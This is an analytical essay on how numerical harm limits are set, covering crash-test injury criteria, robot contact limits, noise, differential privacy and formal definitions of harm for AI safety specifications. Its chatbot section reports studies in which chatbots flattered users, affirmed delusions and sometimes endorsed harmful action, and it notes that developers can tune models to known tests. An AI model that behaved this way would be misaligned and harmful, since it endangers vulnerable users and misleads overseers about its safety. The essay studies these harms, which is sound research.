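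The AAM also proposed letting the small woman's chest decelerate at up to 73 g. NHTSA kept the limit at 60 g because the scaling did not account for older women's weaker bones. This was a reasonable precaution, but the agency was less cautious about the neck, where it allowed for tensed muscles without data on the size of the effect.

Although car makers asked for looser limits elsewhere, they proposed a stricter one for the thigh. NHTSA kept the long-standing limit of 10 kN because the car makers had given no evidence against it. For both the thigh and the child's head, whoever wanted to change the limit had to supply the evidence. This rule tends to preserve old limits, including those originally set with little evidence.

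### Lives, costs and who bears the risk

A larger value judgement in the 2000 rule was how fast to run the crash test for unbelted dummies. To protect an unbelted adult in a fast crash, an air bag has to inflate quickly and forcefully, which endangers anyone sitting too close. By April 2000, investigators had confirmed that air bags had killed 158 people in the United States, 92 of them children. Most of the crashes were slow, and the victims would probably have survived if the air bag had not inflated. By March of that year, air bags had also saved an estimated 5,303 people.

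That is about 34 lives saved for each confirmed death. NHTSA chose the lower of two proposed test speeds, 40 km/h, while it collected more data. It said it was resolving the uncertainty in favour of the people who had been most at risk, such as children and short women. Someone who only counted lives might instead accept a few more deaths among children in return for better protection in fast crashes. Experiments could help estimate how many people each speed would save or kill, but they could not settle whether a child killed by a safety device should count for more than an adult whom a stronger device would have saved.

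Congress also intended "practicable" to include economic factors, though a Senate report called safety "the overriding consideration". NHTSA set out the benefits and costs of the whole rule in a separate section, but when it justified the HIC limit, it didn't compare the cost of a stricter limit with the injuries that limit would prevent. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify a package of requirements without showing that each limit in it strikes the best balance between cost and injuries prevented.

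### Why the robot limits start at pain

The robot committee and the German accident insurers could not have followed the car makers' approach because they lacked injury curves for light contacts. Researchers could, however, measure pain onset in living people without injuring them.

There is also a practical reason to set a stricter limit for robots. A robot could touch the same worker several times a day, whereas most drivers rarely have a severe crash. With five contacts on each of 220 working days, even a 0.1 percent chance of injury per contact would mean about one injury a year. An 11 percent risk of serious injury would be far too high for contact this frequent.

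The Sixth Circuit's definition of objectivity covers how a regulator checks a limit, but not how the limit was chosen. A sensor can check whether a robot exceeds a limit of 140 newtons, so the compliance test can be objective in the court's sense. But the pain limits that came from experiments depend on when volunteers chose to press a button.

The fewer people a contact may hurt, the slower the robot must move, because the standard's spring model makes the permitted speed proportional to the force limit. With Fraunhofer's pain thresholds for slow pressing on the breastbone, setting the limit at the median instead of the third quartile would make the robot about a third slower, and protecting even the most sensitive volunteer would make it 89 percent slower.

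Robotics researchers have also complained about lost speed, but much of their criticism concerns the standard's method for estimating a robot's moving mass, which is a separate question from how much pain to allow.

Nelson Shea, who works for the robot maker Universal Robots, led the work on the 2016 specification and the 2025 revision. She says the group for the revision had 160 experts, mostly from robot makers, companies that install robots, suppliers of accessories and businesses that use robots, with some from testing laboratories and universities. She doesn't mention trade unions or doctors. Industry members know what a robot can do and what a limit would cost, but their companies also gain from faster robots. The German insurers have an opposing interest, since they pay for injuries at work.

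### What changed in the 2025 robot standard

According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years. It moved the contact rules into the main standard without changing their limits, which gave the rules more authority but added no evidence for the limits.

Nelson Shea says that adoption of the standard in the European Union is automatic after publication, while the United States and Canada planned to issue their own versions. She expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027 and told manufacturers they had to comply with the new edition by then.

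Even so, the contact limits have less legal force than HIC. They are in an annex that ISO labels as guidance, so an engineer could presumably justify a different number in a risk assessment. A company that sells a car above NHTSA's limits, however, can be fined, and the Sixth Circuit noted that breaking a valid car standard may also count as negligence in itself. Car limits are only legal minimums, because the court also noted that complying with one is no defence if an injured person sues over a careless design.

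The revised robot standard also applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots on their own. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes a risk assessment for contacts between people and the moving parts of the application. Nelson Shea explains that an application includes the tool, the workpiece, the program and the intended use. A robot maker therefore can't settle how much risk an application poses just by selling an arm with rounded edges and a speed limit.

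Much of the responsibility falls on whoever assembles the application. Many businesses buy the equipment and do this themselves, and Nelson Shea warns that they may wrongly think the requirements don't apply to them. The committee chose the numbers, but a factory engineer decides whether a hand could be trapped, and that decision can change the permitted speed severalfold.

### A pain limit in a lawsuit about humanoids

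On November 21, 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the humanoid robot company in federal court in California. He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that one cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel also says the company "gutted" a safety plan he had prepared for investors.

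Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. He asked for damages and a jury trial. When the first reports appeared, no court had ruled on his claims.

The complaint reportedly alleges that the robot's forces were twenty times the pain threshold. If so, the robot far exceeded a limit meant for contact with people, but the multiple alone doesn't give the risk of a fracture. If the threshold were the standard's 65 newtons for the face, the force would be 1,300 newtons, which would accelerate a freely moving 4.4 kg head at about 30 g. If that lasted 15 milliseconds, HIC would be about 74, roughly a tenth of the car limit.

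That would not make the blow safe. HIC doesn't account for a hard metal finger that concentrates the force on a small area of bone. And if the robot squeezed a head against a wall, the head would hardly accelerate, so HIC would stay near zero however hard the robot pressed. Judging Gruendel's claim about skull fractures would require the shape of the contact and fracture data for that shape, and neither the pain limits nor HIC provides them.

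The standard also covers only part of what Figure plans. Thubron reports that the company forecast more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, but the industrial standard excludes household robots. Its coverage of humanoids in factories is less clear. Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting on The Robot Report's article, argued that the new edition can cover a humanoid's arms, because it includes manipulators on mobile platforms, but not the hazards of the robot moving around the site. If he is right, an engineer could use the standard to check a blow from the robot's hand but would need other rules for the robot falling on someone.

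### Can scientists leave the choice to others?

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wanted stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

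A simple calculation shows how this works for a limit. Let L be the harm done by accepting a limit as safe when it isn't, and S the loss from rejecting a limit that was safe after all. If p is the probability that the limit is safe, accepting it is better on average when:

p > L / (L + S)

If hurting workers is nine times as bad as slowing robots unnecessarily, a committee should be at least 90 percent sure that a limit is safe before accepting it, but 50 percent is enough if the two mistakes are equally bad. The robot committee faces this kind of question over Fraunhofer's lower pressure limits, which came from only eleven people. Whether that is enough evidence to change a standard depends partly on how bad one thinks each mistake is.

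Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let the people who must act on them weigh them. Injury research is unusually well suited to this approach because a risk curve gives probabilities. A biomechanics laboratory can report that a score of 700 corresponds to an 11 percent risk and leave NHTSA to decide whether that is too high.

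Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous and counting none makes it look safer, so scientists have to choose which way to err before they have a probability to report.

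Injury researchers make similar choices, such as whether to treat the peak load in a test as the body's exact tolerance. A committee that receives only the finished injury risk curve can't see how those choices affected it.

Jeffrey's division of labour still works fairly well if researchers publish their test data and show how much the result depends on each choice they made. A regulator who knows that a 4 percent risk on the brain strain curve could plausibly be 13 percent can decide which figure to use when setting the limit. If the regulator sees only the 4 percent, whoever fitted the curve has made part of that decision without the regulator realising it.

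## Noise, privacy and psychological harm tested against the injury model

A regulator can choose a point on a risk curve only if researchers have been able to draw the curve. They have drawn one for broken ribs, with some loss of accuracy. People also want limits on other harms, such as road noise, the exposure of private facts in published statistics, and chatbot conversations that feed a delusion. Whether a number can limit these harms depends on how similar they are to a broken rib.

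### Six conditions behind an injury limit

Bodily injury suits numerical limits because it meets six conditions, at least roughly:

1. *The harm has a local causal mechanism.* A blow bends the rib where it lands, whatever the person thinks about it. This lets researchers apply results from one chest to another, and to cars that nobody has built yet.
2. *The outcome scale is independent of the measurement.* An X-ray shows a broken rib whatever the deflection gauge recorded. If engineers simply defined a chest injury as a deflection above 63 mm, deflection would predict injury perfectly and they would learn nothing about ribs.
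3. *Researchers can repeat tests on surrogates.* Cadavers link a reading to an injury, and dummies let engineers compare two designs before anyone gets hurt.
4. *The dose-response relation is monotone*, meaning that a higher load never lowers the risk. Otherwise a limit could forbid safe loads and allow dangerous ones.
5. *An instrument can read the dose.* Without one, nobody can check whether a product complies.
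6. *The exposure does not adapt to the test.* A steering wheel hits a chest equally hard whether or not a laboratory is recording. If it hit more softly during tests, the results would not carry over to the road.

Even bodily injury does not fully fit the injury model, because physicians set the grades of the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) by consensus and car makers adapted their designs to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) small overlap test.

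### Traffic noise

Hearing damage from noise fits the injury model well. According to WHO's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018), exposure to more than 80 decibels over 40 years of full-time work can cause permanent hearing loss, which a hearing test can confirm. Most people who live beside a road are exposed to much less noise, and they usually complain of annoyance, which only they can report.

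In noise surveys, researchers mostly express exposure as Lden, the average outdoor sound level over 24 hours, with 5 dB added to evening noise and 10 dB to night noise. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy. Residents rate how much the noise has bothered them over the past year, often from 0 to 10, and researchers typically count answers in about the top 28 percent of the scale as "highly annoyed".

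Guski, Schreckenberg and Schuemer (2017), in *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, a review that WHO commissioned, combined 25 road traffic studies with about 34,000 participants into one curve:

%HA = 78.9270 − 3.1162 × Lden + 0.0342 × Lden²

%HA is the percentage of people who are highly annoyed. At 65 dB, the three terms are 78.9, −202.6 and 144.5, which add up to about 21 percent. Guski's team also fitted a road curve without the studies from Asia and from Alpine valleys, and a separate curve for aircraft:

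| Lden | Road, all studies | Road, without Alpine and Asian studies | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 dB | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| 55 dB | 11% | 6% | 27% |
| 65 dB | 21% | 19% | 46% |
| 75 dB | 38% | 41% | 66% |

WHO set its recommended daily noise limits near the level at which 10 percent of people are highly annoyed. The limits are 53 dB for road traffic, 54 dB for railways and 45 dB for aircraft. Separate night-time limits of 45, 44 and 40 dB, respectively, are meant to protect sleep.

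The 10 percent figure is a judgement, and WHO warns that the limits do not mark the point where effects begin. The group first considered 10 percent for annoyance and 5 percent for serious sleep disturbance. It lowered the sleep figure to 3 percent because too many people would still have been affected at 5 percent, but kept 10 percent for annoyance because annoyance is less serious.

The road limit is also stricter because it is based on annoyance rather than a medical outcome. WHO's criterion for heart disease, a 5 percent increase in risk, would have given a limit of about 59 dB. The evidence for heart attacks is even weaker. *Exposure-response relationship between transportation noise and cardiovascular disease outcomes* found 2 percent more heart attacks for every 10 dB of road noise, but the increase was not statistically significant.

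### How well annoyance fits the six conditions

Good instruments exist for measuring noise, but surveys mostly use sound levels that researchers calculate for the outside of a building. WHO estimates that the level indoors is about 10 dB lower with the windows open and 25 dB lower with them closed. Two neighbours with the same recorded exposure can therefore hear levels indoors that differ by 15 dB.

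The outcome scale is independent of the sound level, since residents answer a standard question about their annoyance without seeing any sound readings. But researchers disagree about where "highly annoyed" starts. Some count the top 40 percent of the scale, which classifies more people as highly annoyed than a stricter cutoff would from the same answers.

There is no surrogate for long-term exposure to traffic noise. A few hours of recorded traffic in a laboratory can't reproduce a year of living beside a road, so researchers have to survey residents.

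Annoyance mostly rises with noise. The road noise curve for all studies falls slightly between 40 and 46 dB, but only because the Alpine studies, whose participants were unusually annoyed, supplied all the data at 40 dB. *Assessing Annoyance and Sleep Disturbance Related to Changing Aircraft Noise Context* describes four surveys at Tan Son Nhat airport in Vietnam between 2019 and 2023. In three of them, the noise level separated highly annoyed residents from the others fairly well, but in September 2020, during the pandemic, it did so slightly worse than chance.

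The main difficulty is the mechanism by which noise causes annoyance. Guski and colleagues describe annoyance as a mixture of disturbed activities, anger at the source and the feeling that one can do little about it. WHO lists a resident's attitude to the source and the belief that the authorities have behaved badly among the possible influences. The same sound can therefore annoy people more after a dispute about a new runway. In Guski's data, people living near airports with recent or planned changes were mostly more annoyed than people elsewhere at the same noise level.

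This helps explain why results vary so much between populations. At 65 dB of road noise, the estimated share of people who are highly annoyed ranges from 0.78 percent in a small Vietnamese study to 56.41 percent in the Austrian Inn valley. Leaving out the Alpine and Asian studies raises the level at which 10 percent are highly annoyed from 53 to about 59 dB, which is more than three times the sound energy. Guski's team rated the evidence for the road noise curve as low quality. WHO rated the annoyance evidence as moderate and made a strong recommendation, whereas its rules allow only a conditional one when the evidence is low quality.

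Later surveys have widened the range. Benz, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Annoyance and Sleep Disturbance Due to Road Traffic and Railway Noise*, found that 10 percent of their German sample were already highly annoyed by road traffic at 35 dB. But they used the looser cut-off, and only 7.1 percent of the people they contacted took part. They also modelled only major roads, so someone on a busy side street could be exposed to noise well above the recorded level.

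Annoyance at a given noise level can also change over time. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed more than 10,000 people near 20 airports. Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA releases long awaited study on noise annoyance* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that 60 to 71 percent were highly annoyed at an average of 65 dB in 2016, compared with 12.3 percent in the 1992 data behind the FAA's noise standard. Differences in survey method may account for some of the increase. Crash engineers have not had to discard their risk curves in this way, because people's bodies have not changed this much in a generation.

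A noise survey might change what people report, though not the sound itself, because someone fighting a new runway has a reason to report more annoyance. The FAA tried to prevent this by listing aircraft noise among 13 environmental concerns, according to its *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*. Airport operators can also adapt by replacing many quiet night flights with a few loud ones. This can lower the average noise level for the night, but WHO notes that the loudest moment often determines whether people wake up.

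### Privacy and ε

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about published data. It limits how much the result can depend on any one person's record, usually by adding random noise. A procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0, your record makes no difference to what the procedure publishes. As ε grows, the published data may reveal more about you.

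Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

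If you thought there was a 10 percent chance that your neighbour had cheated, a "yes" raises your estimate to 25 percent. The neighbour can still blame the coin. If 100 of 1,000 people have cheated, about 300 will say "yes", and the researchers can estimate the number of cheaters from that total because they know how often the coins produce a false answer. If they repeat the survey with new coin flips, a second "yes" raises your estimate to 50 percent. The two values of ε add up to 2.2, and statisticians call ε a privacy budget because it accumulates in this way.

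The 2020 US Census was a much larger application. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) calls it arguably the highest-stakes use of formal privacy, because census figures determine how states draw electoral districts and how the government distributes money. The Census Bureau's algorithm adds random noise to the counts and then makes them consistent with one another. The Bureau can divide its privacy budget between questions and levels of geography (*Census TopDown*, 2022).

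According to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), the Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the total privacy budget as a matter of policy. Nobody derived it from injury data. The Bureau published its code and demonstration tables based on 2010 records, so people who rely on census data could see how much accuracy the noise removed. No comparable table showed how many people a given budget would protect from harm.

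Even the number itself takes some interpretation. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the system counts privacy loss with a related parameter, ρ. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Here δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee with ε alone would fail. For example, if ρ = 1, ε is 8.4 when δ is one in a million and 10.6 when δ is one in ten billion. The permitted ratio e^ε is then about 4,600 in the first case and 40,000 in the second, for the same published tables. With a ratio of 4,600, the guarantee would allow an attacker to go from a 1 percent suspicion to 98 percent certainty. A real attacker might learn far less, since ε only gives an upper bound.

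### What ε leaves out

Privacy meets two of the six conditions better than rib fractures do. Mathematicians can calculate ε from the algorithm without a sensor, provided the code implements the algorithm correctly. The privacy guarantee also holds against every possible attacker, including one who adapts to the algorithm or already knows a great deal, and no injury criterion offers a similar guarantee.

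The other conditions mostly fail because ε measures disclosure rather than harm. The same ε can apply to a tenant's age and to the fact that an extra relative lives in the flat in breach of the lease. A landlord who learned both would probably ignore the age but might evict the family over the relative. Because the harm depends on what other people do with the information, it has no local mechanism and no equivalent of the AIS to grade it. Researchers can repeat attacks on old or synthetic records, but these tests measure how many records an attacker can identify, not how many people are harmed as a result.

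The bound on disclosure rises with ε by definition, but harm does not necessarily rise with it. Suppose census tables show that most people in a neighbourhood belong to one ethnic group, and a lender then refuses to lend to anyone there. The tables would look almost the same without any one resident's record, so under differential privacy the refusals don't count as a privacy violation, even though they leave the residents worse off. A strict limit on ε can therefore leave people exposed to serious harm from what the statistics correctly show about their group.

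### Conversations with AI systems

Psychologists have questionnaires for loneliness and emotional dependence, and psychiatrists can diagnose psychosis, but neither group has an agreed way to measure the dose of chatbot conversation and plot it against these outcomes.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot (engaging voice, neutral voice and text) and three types of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5, and how much participants socialised with other people.

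This is a good design for finding out whether a type of chatbot changes the average score. But both questions the researchers registered in advance are about the kind of conversation, not the amount. If the heaviest users are also the loneliest, their loneliness may have come first. Someone would also have to decide how large a change in the average score counts as harm.

The amount of use may be the wrong measure of dose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which examines the same four outcomes, argues that high usage alone can't explain them. It also cites earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness. If a little conversation helps and a lot harms, or if it helps some people and harms others, then harm doesn't consistently increase with use, and a limit on minutes could take away something useful.

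Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. According to Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, the team sorted the logs' 391,562 messages using 28 codes for behaviour such as flattery. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering.

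Singh (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* that over 15 percent of the users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking and that the chatbots agreed with more than half of these. When users expressed violent ideas, the chatbots supported harmful action in about 10 percent of replies.

These figures describe what chatbots did in conversations that went badly. They can't show the risk to an ordinary user, just as the CIREN database of injured car occupants can't show an injury rate. Futurism reports delusional ideas in nearly half of all messages, from users and chatbots together. Assuming users and chatbots wrote about the same number of messages, that matches Singh's 15 percent only if roughly four in five chatbot messages were delusional. The two articles probably rely on different codes, and any limit would have to specify which code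 it uses.

The clinical evidence concerns more serious outcomes, but there is less of it. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 press reports. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* reports his conclusion that chatbots may amplify delusions, especially in vulnerable people, though it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" because there is so far no evidence of other psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations.

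*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre in which 61 percent of the cases were patients in their first episode of psychosis. This would suggest that first-episode patients are more vulnerable only if they made up less than 61 percent of all the centre's patients with psychosis. Even then, the explanation may be that people who are becoming ill talk to chatbots more. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a paper that links "extensive" use to severe outcomes including suicide, but a limit on use would need a number.

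Simulated users are the closest thing to a crash test dummy. Moore had earlier used them to test chatbots that claimed to offer therapy, and found that the chatbots often responded inappropriately to signs of a crisis. These tests are repeatable and their transcripts are easy to record. But no risk curve yet links the results to injuries in real people, and the same is true of the ankle sensors in the THOR-05F dummy.

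Chatbots also fail the sixth condition more clearly than noise or cars do. Their responses depend on the user, so exposure varies from person to person, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. Companies also replace their models quickly. Most of the conversations Moore's team studied involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI had discontinued by the time the results appeared. A threshold based on those logs might not apply to later models.

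### Whether subjective harms can have limits

The best argument for applying the injury model to these harms is that pain is subjective too. The robot standard's pressure limits are based on volunteers' reports of pain, which were separate from the force reading and rose with it. That relationship was enough to set a limit. Annoyance surveys and loneliness scales also record what people report. A limit doesn't have to predict each person's reaction. WHO accepts that some people will be highly annoyed by noise and sets its values to try to keep their share near 10 percent.

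The counterargument is that people differ more in how they respond to meaning than to pressure. The noise data give this some support. Sound level accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in annoyance with aircraft and 11 percent for road traffic, whereas chest compression accounted for roughly half of the variation in injury grade in the cadaver tests. The comparison is rough because laboratory tests control far more than surveys do.

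Pain thresholds vary as well. In Fraunhofer's tests on the breastbone, the highest threshold was 16 times the lowest. The noise level at which 10 percent of people are highly annoyed ranges from 35 dB in Benz's sample to 59 dB in Guski's lowland European studies, also a factor of about 16 in sound pressure. Some of that gap comes from the different cut-offs and the missing side streets. The gap is also between whole populations, and individuals within each population differ too.

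So subjectivity alone is a poor reason to reject a limit. It is a bigger problem when people's responses depend heavily on things nobody has measured. Countries can partly deal with this for noise by surveying their own residents and updating their curves. Chatbots are much harder because the worst harms may fall on a few vulnerable people. Suppose one user in 10,000 is close to psychosis, and flattering replies raise that person's risk from 1 to 20 percent without affecting anyone else. The average risk then rises by only 0.002 percentage points, and a trial with 1,000 participants would probably include none of these vulnerable users.

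A regulator could instead limit the chatbot's behaviour, such as how often it agrees with delusional statements. According to Singh, attorneys general from 42 American states asked AI companies in December 2025 for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Moore's team has shown that researchers can count such replies. But without a risk curve, nobody can tell how much of the harm would be prevented by cutting the rate of agreement from 50 to 5 percent.

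## Formal definitions of harm for AI safety specifications

Nobody knows how to measure exposure to bad advice, so a chatbot can't have a limit like the one on chest compression. An alternative is what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This definition covers a lost job as easily as a broken rib and doesn't need a sensor, but it requires knowing what would otherwise have happened.

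### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent recovery rate, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

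In a simplified form, the harm done by an action a that led to outcome y is:

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here y* is an outcome that a default action, such as giving no treatment, could have led to. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. U is the utility of an outcome, or how good it is for the person. The formula adds up only the cases in which the default would have been better, so cases in which it would have been worse can't cancel the harm.

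If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under treatment but would have lived without it. This is zero for treatment 1. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit is the probability that a patient lives under treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, so an algorithm that only maximises survival ranks the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract the harm again, multiplied by a weight λ, from the probability of survival, which is 0.8 for both treatments. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

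They also applied the formula to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that has the best average effect, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 percent but the average effect by only 2 percent.

Richens and colleagues prove that penalising bad outcomes more heavily after some actions than others can't replace such comparisons in every environment. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in the environment will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely.

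### What a trial can't measure

The figure of 0.1 depends on how treatment 2 works, which a clinical trial would not reveal. If researchers gave treatment 2 to one group and nothing to another, 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second would survive. Those results are consistent with a harm of zero, if everyone who died under treatment would have died anyway, and with a harm of 0.2, if they would all have lived without it.

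Treatment 1 would produce exactly the same trial results as the other treatment. Richens and colleagues assume that the causal model is known, and say that researchers can still calculate an upper bound on the harm if it isn't. But the bound calculated from the trial alone is 0.2 for both treatments, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The same problem affects research on chatbots. Suppose a trial finds that a chatbot leaves average loneliness unchanged. The chatbot may have affected nobody, or it may have made 5 percent of users lonelier and another 5 percent less lonely by the same amount. The formula counts harm only in the second case, but the average is the same in both.

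### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default utility instead of a default action. The default utility is a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

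Under the usual test for causation, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a more flexible test, in which one can remove the action while holding other facts at their actual values. This matters when something else was about to cause the same outcome, which philosophers call preemption.

In an example used by Beckers and colleagues, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball kills Batman, which it doesn't, because he is already dead. If they hold that variable fixed at its actual value and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him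 if the default is being alive.

Richens and colleagues get the same answer for a similar case, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, by counting the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob and leaving out its effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to count gives the modeller too much freedom to get the result they want. The objection is reasonable, but their own method also depends on the modeller's choices, because their test would show no harm either without the extra variable for what the cannonball does.

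Preemption would come up often with AI systems. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, its developer could point out that a rival chatbot would have given the same answer. Under a simple comparison, the first chatbot would then have done no harm, and the rival's developer could use the same excuse. Both of the more refined definitions can avoid this result, as long as the world model represents each chatbot's answer separately.

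### Harming someone or failing to help

A definition of harm also shouldn't count every missed chance to do good. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

Both papers use a default to explain why Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the clubs. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to keep the clubs, so Batman did nothing worse than the default. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is Robin's wellbeing without the clubs, and Robin hasn't fallen below it. The defaults change with the circumstances, so a shop assistant who withholds clubs a customer has paid for does harm the customer. Beckers and colleagues think not tipping a waiter is a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where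 nobody expects them.

So neither definition settles what people are entitled to. Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it makes people state what they disagree about. In a safety specification it is also a weakness, because a company that wrote its own could set the default so low that its system would never count as harming anyone.

The two definitions can disagree when a sensible action turns out badly. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula by Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because the doctor's action matches the default. Beckers and colleagues would say that the doctor harmed the patient, though by accident. Richens and colleagues could say so too if they made "no treatment" the default, as they did for the two treatments. They would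 then need a reason to use different defaults for different questions.

The formula is useful to engineers because it measures the amount of harm and works with continuous quantities such as drug doses. The definition by Beckers and colleagues only determines whether harm occurred, although they developed a quantitative version in a separate paper. They acknowledge that checking their definition is computationally intractable in general, but expect most practical models to be small enough to check.

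### One crash, two world models

Beckers and colleagues also describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob less badly than hitting the stationary car would have. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0 to hitting the stationary car, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 1 to no injury.

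Suppose the world model contains only two options, steering into the fence or carrying on. If carrying on is the default, Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives zero harm and a benefit of 0.5. Beckers and colleagues say the car harmed Bob, because he could expect not to be injured, but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse.

Bob claims that he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If the model includes this option and he is right, his car strictly harmed him. If alerting him is also the default, the formula gives a harm of 0.5 instead of zero. The crash and the injury are the same in both models.

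A world model for either definition therefore has to predict what would have happened if the system had taken other options. It also needs a default and a utility for each outcome. For a robot's contact limit, engineers only have to predict the force or energy of the contact.

### What advocates want to specify

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI lets developers use a set of world models, which don't have to be complete, and a set of specifications. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of breaking a specification. Where feasible, they want the model to overestimate the range of possible effects, as SARA shield does with a person's movements. For the two treatments, a cautious verifier would have to assume the highest harm consistent with the trial results, which is 0.2 for both.

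According to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that developers could prove that physical machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers behave safely. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, and compared this to the law on selling drugs.

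As evidence that proofs are feasible, he described an automated method that extracted Python code from a neural network trained to add numbers. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He called this a toy example, and addition, unlike most tasks, has an exact specification. The comparison with drugs also doesn't quite support proofs, because drug regulators rely mainly on trials in people rather than on a mathematical model of the body.

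The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), director Nora Ammann describes a specification that would use a counterfactual directly, by capping the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

A specification that sets a 5 percent limit on harm would have to state whether it limits the increase in risk or the probability of harming someone who would otherwise have been fine. Both treatments meet the first limit, because each lowers the risk of death from 50 to 20 percent. Treatment 2 fails the second, because 10 percent of patients die who would have lived without it.

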